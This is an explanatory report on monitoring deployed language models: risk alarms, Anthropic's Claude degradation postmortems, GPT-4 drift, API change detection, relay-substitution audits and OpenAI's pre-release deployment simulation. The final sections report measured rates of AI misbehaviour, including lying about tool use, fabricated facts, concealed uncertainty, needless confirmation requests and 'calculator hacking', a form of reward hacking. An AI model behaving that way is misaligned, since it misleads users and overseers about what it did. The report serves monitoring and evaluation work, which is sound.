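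A betting argument shows how such a guarantee is possible. Someone starts with $1 and bets repeatedly that the error rate is above the tolerated level, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly at that level. If the error rate is at or below that level, the bets make no money on average, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore evidence, at the 5% level, that the error rate is too high. Li's test on the fixed items uses this argument, and it raised a false alarm in 3% of runs.

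Confidence intervals that remain valid as data accumulate are wider than ordinary ones. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) found that their intervals could stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. Still, an interval twice as wide needs about four times as much data for the same precision. PPRM uses one of their bounds.

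### When PPRM raises an alarm

PPRM monitors the running risk, which is the average risk over all the time steps since monitoring began. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the operator estimates the source risk (the risk under normal conditions) and an upper bound on it.
2. The operator chooses a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable rise.
3. At each step, a labelling model supplies "synthetic labels" for the new inputs, and a few inputs also get true labels. The prediction-powered formula combines them into an estimate for that step.
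4. PPRM averages the estimates so far and computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the running risk.
5. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound on the source risk plus the tolerance.

Suppose the error rate at launch was at most 12%, and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. The alarm goes off when the lower bound passes 17%. An estimate of 18% with a lower bound of 14% would not set it off.

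The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. This holds however inaccurate the labelling model is, because a bad model only makes the estimates noisier. The weight on the synthetic labels can change from step to step, as long as the operator sets it using only earlier data.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* introduced the same alarm rule in 2021, using only true labels. PPRM with a weight of 0 on the synthetic labels is essentially that method, so comparing it with PPRM at a nonzero weight shows how much the synthetic labels contribute.

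Other sequential alarms, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), use no labels after deployment. Their guarantees depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model's calibration.

### How much sooner the alarm came

The experiments supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. In the first, a traditional image classifier received increasingly noisy photographs, and a larger classifier supplied the synthetic labels. The risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about 800, while a method without labels raised none during the experiment. PPRM's advantage was slightly smaller in a test that used the classifier's own confidence instead of the larger classifier, and a different measure of loss. There, PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only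 method at about 790.

The second experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from five collections, including medical examinations and tests of common sense. From step 200, it also received harder questions, chosen because another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered them incorrectly. The risk rose above the tolerated level at step 280. The labels-only method raised an alarm at about step 530 and PPRM at about step 500. The table shows the average step at which PPRM raised an alarm with each of five labelling models, from weakest to strongest.

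| Labelling model | Weight fixed at 1 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With a fixed weight, adding synthetic labels from the weakest model hardly improved on using true labels alone. In tests on images, a fixed weight could delay the alarm if the labelling model was inaccurate, while the adaptive version did about as well as using true labels alone. With GPT-4.1, which gave the best result, the alarm came about 170 steps after the risk became too high, instead of about 250. This saved about 80 of 530 true labels but required synthetic labels for more than 6,000 other questions. The saving is modest, but useful if an expert has to supply the labels.

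The gain is small partly because adding and subtracting synthetic labels widens the range of possible estimates. With a weight of 1, the estimate for a single step can be anywhere from −1 to 2, although an error rate lies between 0 and 1. The anytime-valid bound has to allow for this wider range, so the labelling model helps only if it reduces the noise enough to compensate.

The false-alarm rate stayed below its target of 15% at every step in a test without a harmful shift. The alarm times above come from experiments that allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 25%. An operator who wanted at most 5% would have to wait longer for a real alarm.

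The questions given to Qwen2-VL-2B had known answers, which served as the true labels. The labelling models answered the same questions, and a program compared the results. For open-ended requests, the judge would have to mark each answer as good or bad, and people would do the same for the random sample. The formula would still work because it uses only these marks, but the experiments do not show how it performs when human graders are slow or disagree.

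### What the alarm can miss

Like the correction in the previous section, this estimate inherits the human graders' mistakes. If a model gives a plausible but wrong legal argument and the graders accept it, the correction will move the estimate towards their verdict even if the judge caught the mistake. Dorner and colleagues point out that even experts find newly released models increasingly difficult to evaluate. For personal advice, where there is no agreed right answer, the alarm can at most detect that people following a given rubric would fail more answers than before.

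A running average also reacts more slowly the longer the model has been in use. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% and the operator tolerates 15%. The running risk passes 15% after another 67 steps if the jump comes after 200 steps, but after another 667 if it comes after 2,000. The statistical delay adds to this wait. A temporary fault may never trigger the alarm. After 2,000 steps at 10%, a fault that raises the error rate to 30% for 200 steps raises the average only to 11.8%.

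The operator can restart the average every month, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* describes a more thorough method that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This method guarantees a minimum average time until a false alarm instead of limiting the probability of ever having one. If each test has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000, that average time is at least 1,000 steps.

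Averaging over topics can hide a problem in the same way. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell slightly on one topic, and the cheap judge that graded every answer could not detect the drop. A monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic could detect the drop with the same number of checks.

Rare failures need far more labels. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 contains no dangerous answers 82% of the time. Finding no failures in 200 graded answers rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%. Grading more of the answers that the judge flags, and weighting the grades to correct for this oversampling, helps with failures the judge detects. Failures it misses turn up only in the sample of unflagged answers, as rarely as before.

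Finally, people may not be allowed to read a random sample. The Microsoft engineers who built the drift detector described earlier cannot read users' prompts at all. Another company might let its staff read conversations only from users who consent. Suppose these conversations make up 60% of the traffic and have an estimated error rate of 18%. The human grades can't be used to estimate how often the judge is wrong on the other 40%, so without a further assumption, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 11% to 51%. The operator can narrow the range by assuming that the judge makes the same mistakes on both groups, but this may be false, because people who discuss their health or their marriage may be the least likely to consent.

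## Faults in the Claude service in 2025 and 2026, and tests for a changed model

Anthropic has described two periods in which its assistant Claude gave worse answers even though neither users' requests nor the right answers had changed. The 2025 decline came from the infrastructure that runs the models, and the 2026 decline came from the settings, software and system prompt of Claude Code, a product in which Claude works on a user's programs. Users noticed both declines, and their reports helped Anthropic find the causes.

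| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 16 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Errors in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
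| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour |
| Limit on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code |

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains that the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more ordinary requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet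 4 requests were misrouted.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered someone, that person's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. Some people therefore got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's service, misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

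The second bug was a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug affected the step in which software discards unlikely tokens and picks one at random from those that remain. On TPUs, several chips share this work. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different chips could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for one case of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 they replaced it with what they believed was a proper fix, which exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens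 sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but no one immediately connected the jump to that day's routing change. Three bugs were producing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the degradation looked random.

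Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and gives the change to a small "canary" group of users first. The company admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that puts a stray character into a program may see the error message, remove the character and pass the test, but a user would have waited longer and paid for more tokens. Anthropic also ran its evaluations regularly but not continuously on the production systems, where the misrouting occurred.

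Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not simply collect the bad answers and look for common features.

Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. It added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly less efficient one, and promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

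### A large fault in a small share of traffic

Anthropic has not published how much worse the answers from the wrong servers were. If, for example, 90% of answers were normally acceptable but only 60% were on affected requests, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall share of acceptable answers would fall by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 percentage points.

Suppose an operator grades a random sample of answers from before the fault and another from during it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a test at the 5% level, each sample needs about

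n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of acceptable answers before and during the fault. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call the test's power.

| Share of requests affected | Overall quality | Fall | Graded answers needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 89.76% | 0.24 points | 248,000 |
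| 16% | 85.2% | 4.8 points | 740 |
| 100% | 60% | 30 points | 29 |

Human graders could not grade enough answers to detect the fault in the first row. A language model could grade that many, but its own errors would shrink the measured fall in accuracy further, and a tiny change in the mix of requests could produce the same fall. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, moving one percentage point of the traffic from easy to hard lowers accuracy by 0.25 points. Sticky routing makes the fault even harder to detect, because several bad answers to the same person carry less information than the same number spread over many people.

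The last row suggests that comparing servers is better. If the logs record which server produced each answer, the operator can compare about 29 answers from the faulty servers with 29 from the others. An operator who doesn't know which part of the traffic is affected could divide it into, for example, 50 groups by model, hardware and server type. Testing each group at the 0.1% level keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%. Each group then needs about 63 graded answers, or about 3,150 in total.

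This works only if one of the groups roughly matches the set of answers affected by the fault. A group in which a tenth of the answers came from faulty servers would show a fall of only 3 points. The groups must also receive comparable requests. Anthropic had set up the long-context servers for very long inputs, so a fair comparison would have needed to use only the short requests that ended up there.

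An individual user may notice a fault of this kind long before it shows in the average. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 44 requests would have a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second set of faults came from deliberate product changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces a month of complaints to three such changes. Users had complained that Claude Code was less intelligent, forgetful or repetitive, or that it made odd choices of tool, and some had used up their allowances unexpectedly fast.

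The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company accepted that tradeoff. The tests could not measure how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. Anthropic told users about the new default and made the setting easier to find, but most of them left it at medium. An operator who judged satisfaction by how many people switched back would have concluded that most were content. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

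The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save users money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. The service also keeps a temporary processed copy of each conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. This copy was gone after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user returned, to reduce the text that had to be processed again. Because of a bug, the software dropped reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why users' allowances ran out faster.

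The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later had Claude Opus 4.7 review the original code changes with access to the related code, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

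In the third change, released with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

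A benchmark of a few hundred tasks can easily miss a drop of that size. If success falls from 80% to 77%, the formula above requires about 2,900 tasks for each version of the prompt. Running the same tasks under both versions reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If the result changes on 10% of tasks, about 860 tasks are enough. However many tasks the benchmark has, it will miss the drop if none of them needs a longer answer.

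InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to study problems less before editing, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both changes can be measured without knowing the correct answers, and they fit the causes that Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all of her claims. Earlier editing is only a proxy for worse work, since it may save time on a simple task.

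Audits like this matter most when Claude works unsupervised. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person can correct a weaker model during a conversation, but in an automated pipeline the damage may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might reduce intelligence would go through a longer trial and a gradual release. More of its staff would also use the exact version that customers have. Wider staff use might not have exposed the caching bug, because the display change hid it even when engineers tested public versions.

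Anthropic credits the people who sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples online. These faults annoyed the users who encountered them, unlike the flattery in GPT-4o a year earlier, which raised users' ratings. Even so, Anthropic again found it hard to distinguish the early complaints from normal variation.

### Behaviour and ability in the 2023 study of ChatGPT

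In both incidents, the faults lay outside the model's weights, and Claude could do as well as before once Anthropic had repaired the system around it. Users often describe declines like these as the model getting less intelligent. An argument about GPT-4 in 2023 shows how easily testers can mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of ability.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. These are some of the results from the revised study, published in October 2023.

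| GPT-4's task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime, all 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Other numbers only | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Write a program that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same, with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answer multi-step questions through an agent program | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The first version of the study tested only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers with no prime factor below 30. The March version classified nearly all of these as prime too, while the June version classified nearly every number as composite, so a test of only composite numbers would have shown GPT-4 improving. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that only the guess had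 changed.

The revised study includes composite numbers drawn from the whole range between 1,000 and 20,000. Many of these have an obvious factor such as 2 or 5, which may explain why the March version of GPT-4 got 70% of them right. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the June version mostly gave only its verdict, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

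In the programming tests, the June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code. A chat window would use these marks to display the code neatly, but they made the answer unusable for a program that ran it directly. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved more problems than the March one. A company that ran GPT-4's output automatically would have seen its success rate fall by four fifths, although the code itself had improved.

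Formatting also had the opposite effect in the agent program. The March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form the program could not read, so better formatting may account for part of the large rise by June.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of ability, because prompts and programs built around a model stop working. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but thought the lack of release notes might matter more. The study does not show a secret change, however, because OpenAI offered the two models it compared as separate versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

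An unchanged system can give different answers to the same question by chance, so any test for a changed system must first measure how often this happens. When Chen and colleagues put the same survey questions to GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of its opinions changed between runs of the March version and 7.0% between runs of the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed.

### Comparing samples of answers

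Companies that build on a language model usually send it requests through an interface called an API. An endpoint is the address where a provider offers a particular model. Customers cannot inspect the model's weights, and repeating a full benchmark is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention an outside project, DailyBench, that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

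Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a cheaper method that needs no correct answers. It tests whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same system:

1. The auditor sends a fixed set of prompts several times to the endpoint and to a trusted reference, which may be the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date.
2. For each prompt, a program compares pairs of answers and counts the positions at which they have the same character or token.
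3. The distance between the two systems is the average match within the first set, plus the average match within the second, minus twice the average match between the sets.
4. The program shuffles the answers between the sets many times and records how often chance alone produces a distance at least as large.

Suppose two answers from the same system match at 12 out of 50 positions on average, and answers from different systems match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes at the 5% level that the systems differ.

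In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were either quantized (their weights stored less precisely to save money) or watermarked (their words chosen in a pattern that software can recognise later). The test could also detect fine-tuning on code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. The prompts do not have to concern the subject of the change, because training changes weights that the model uses for many tasks.

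Gao and colleagues then examined 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each test was set to raise a false alarm at most 1% of the time, so chance cannot plausibly account for 11 failures. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers state that no audited provider, including Together, saw the research before its release.

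A different output is not necessarily worse. On programming problems with automatic tests, the measured distance between two systems' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them. Two systems that both fail nearly every problem can still have very different outputs, because their wrong answers can differ.

### A test that reads one token

The text of an answer shows only which tokens the model sampled. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain much more information. Log probability tracking, a method by Chauvin and colleagues, uses the single letter "x" as its prompt and requests one token in reply.

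Log probabilities fluctuate even when the system has not changed, because they depend slightly on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. The method averages each token's log probability over several requests, compares the averages from two periods, and takes the mean of the absolute differences. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.20 and −2.30 last week and −0.62, −1.05 and −2.33 this week. The differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so the statistic is 0.10. To check whether 0.10 is unusual, the method repeatedly shuffles the requests between the two weeks and recomputes the statistic.

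To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion weights. They compared their method with model equality testing and with repeated runs of 100 algebra questions. The AUROC here is the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one.

| | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
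| Algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |

The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning on a single example, at about a thousandth of the cost of model equality testing. Its overall lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error. All three methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

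Low costs allowed Chauvin and colleagues to query 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them at endpoints serving open-weight models, but had no independent record of what had happened. Of the providers they asked, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

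Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text of the replies. They look for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply, and set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, as low as possible. At a temperature of 1, a small change that puts one of the tied tokens ahead by 0.05 on the model's internal scale raises its probability from 50% to 51%. At a temperature of 0.01, the same change raises it to 99%, so a few repeated requests can reveal the change.

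An auditor finds such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different replies. For most commercial endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The resulting test performed about as well as those that use log probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text. But a change in the model can break the ties, and the auditor may then have to search again. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids the search by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint.

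### Relay services and partial substitution

Many customers buy access through relay services, which resell models from several developers under one interface. A dishonest relay could charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a test based on the characteristic favourites that models have when asked to choose at random. The auditor sends five requests to choose from a list, for example of numbers or colours, 50 times each. The auditor then compares the frequencies of the answers with those in 1,000 stored replies from a trusted source, and combines the five results into one.

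An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis. For these models, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over the real model and 15 possible substitutes. The models included current ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The test also raised alarms when the relay served the right model with different settings. For DeepSeek Flash, moderate changes, such as a system prompt asking for lowercase answers, raised an alarm in at least 99% of audits. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, raised one in at most 31% of audits. These are false alarms if the customer wants to know whether the relay is cheating, but correct if the customer wants to know whether the served system has changed, because the system prompt is part of that system.

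A relay may also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. In simulations, Miao and colleagues estimated the substituted share with a typical error of about 6 percentage points when the true share was one half, and below 2 points with ten times as many requests. But a relay that recognises the test prompts could send just those to the real model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reduce this risk by using ordinary user requests, each sent only once. For each request, they generate many answers from their own copy of the model and rank the provider's answer among them by how likely its words are. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly. The auditor needs a copy of the model, so the method suits open-weight models but not Claude.

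A fault that affects a small share of requests is as hard to detect with these tests as with averages of quality. If an auditor had sent 250 independent requests to Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, about two would have gone to the wrong servers, and there is a 13% chance that none would have. An auditor sending one request an hour would have had an 82% chance of missing the fault over a whole day.

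*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing one model with another from changes at an endpoint whose provider believes it is still serving the same model. Combining many observations helps to tell two models apart because it averages out the variation within each. In August 2025, the variation within a single model was the problem, since the quality of an answer depended on which server produced it. To find such a fault, an auditor has to keep results from different servers, or at least different connections, separate.

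### What fixed probes miss

An alarm from any of these tests does not show whether the answers have improved or worsened, or why the system changed. At one endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues found that the token probabilities had stayed the same and only the text attached to them had changed, probably because of a superficial change in the software that splits text into tokens. A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also react to many harmless updates. Chauvin and colleagues propose using such a test to decide when a more expensive investigation is worthwhile.

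The reverse error, taking the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong, is more serious, because the probes may never have reached the fault. All three changes of 2026 affected Claude Code and related products, but Anthropic reports that the API was unaffected. A test that sent the letter "x" to the API every hour would have correctly found no change while Claude Code users were getting worse answers. The tester would have had to use Claude Code itself, with a customer's version and default settings, to detect the lower reasoning effort or the length limit.

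Even that would not have exposed the caching bug in a short test. Finding it required a session in which Claude had already reasoned, followed by a pause of more than an hour and several more turns. A tester could have asked Claude to choose between two designs, waited 61 minutes, continued for a few turns and then requested a change that depended on the reasons for the choice. The tester could then have compared the results with those from the same session without the pause. If the pause lowered the success rate from 90% to 60%, about 29 sessions of each kind would be enough to give the 80% chance of detection used above.

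Thinking of the pause beforehand is the hard part. Ten such conditions, each present or absent, allow 1,024 combinations, and two of the conditions that mattered in 2026 were experiments unrelated to the bug. Customers' sessions contain many of the combinations that testers fail to imagine, but privacy controls may prevent engineers from reading those sessions.

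## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting behaviour from past conversations

OpenAI has begun to use its customers' past conversations to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method and try it on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI and publish only overall rates, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment.

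### Replaying a conversation with a new model

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in service and GPT-5.4 is nearly ready. The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest. The part it keeps is the prefix.
2. **Regenerate.** GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
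4. **Forecast.** A language model grades every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the same grader with the same instructions grades GPT-5.4's real replies, which gives the realised rate.

For example, a user may have asked GPT-5.2 for a cover letter, received a draft and then written "check the company's address". The simulation keeps those three messages and has GPT-5.4 answer the last one. If GPT-5.4 falsely claims to have looked up the address, the grader should flag the reply for lying about tools.

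Fixed offline evaluations often use questions chosen for their difficulty. In OpenAI's set of hard prompts, GPT-5.4 produced forbidden violent content in 16.9% of cases and forbidden sexual content in 6.7%. In real use, sexual content was far more common, at 110 replies per 100,000 compared with 14 for violent content. A random sample of ordinary conversations gives rates on the same scale as real use, so OpenAI can later check them against the rates it observes there.

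Unlike monitoring after release, the method doesn't expose users to the new model. But it relies on what people wrote to the old model and covers only a single reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early trials with several turns.

### How the forecasts did

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they reply. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, API use and conversations with attached files.

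OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts cover the last three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, around the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April. It first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so it made the second set after the release but before seeing the outcomes.

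The table shows eight of the 20 rates, per 100,000 replies. The first four forecasts were closer to the outcome than GPT-5.2's rate was, and the last four were further away.

| | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
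| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the hard prompts. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. Three concern extremism, where the hard prompts produced no failures with any model, so their rates were tied at zero. Williams and colleagues count these ties as wrong predictions. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10.

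When smaller changes are included, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. Without extremism, the two are almost equal, at 17 and 16 out of 24. A test set with no failures gives an operator no information about direction, so the ties are a weakness of the hard prompts. But the 92% also depends on selecting the large changes, which an operator can't identify until after release.

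Forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with the realised rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

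Overall, the simulation did not forecast better than assuming that rates would stay the same. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It scored better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less, for which a forecast of no change was already close.

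The average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but would have done much worse if lying about tools were excluded. Twenty categories and one blind forecast are too few to show which approach is better.

The simulation also estimated six of nine rates of harmful content more accurately than a formula fitted to the hard prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because after seeing the outcomes they corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation.

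### Calculator hacking

The largest miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic, such as 48 × 17, while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies this as reward hacking, behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developers wanted.

The rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2's, to 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. An operator relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had nearly disappeared. In 700,000 replies, the forecast rate gives about 12 cases and the actual rate about 246.

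The audit step did better on calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it detected the behaviour, so they would have known about it before the real release. They know of no other significant new form of deception or similar misconduct in ChatGPT over the period. Detecting one common behaviour in retrospect is limited evidence that the audit would detect others.

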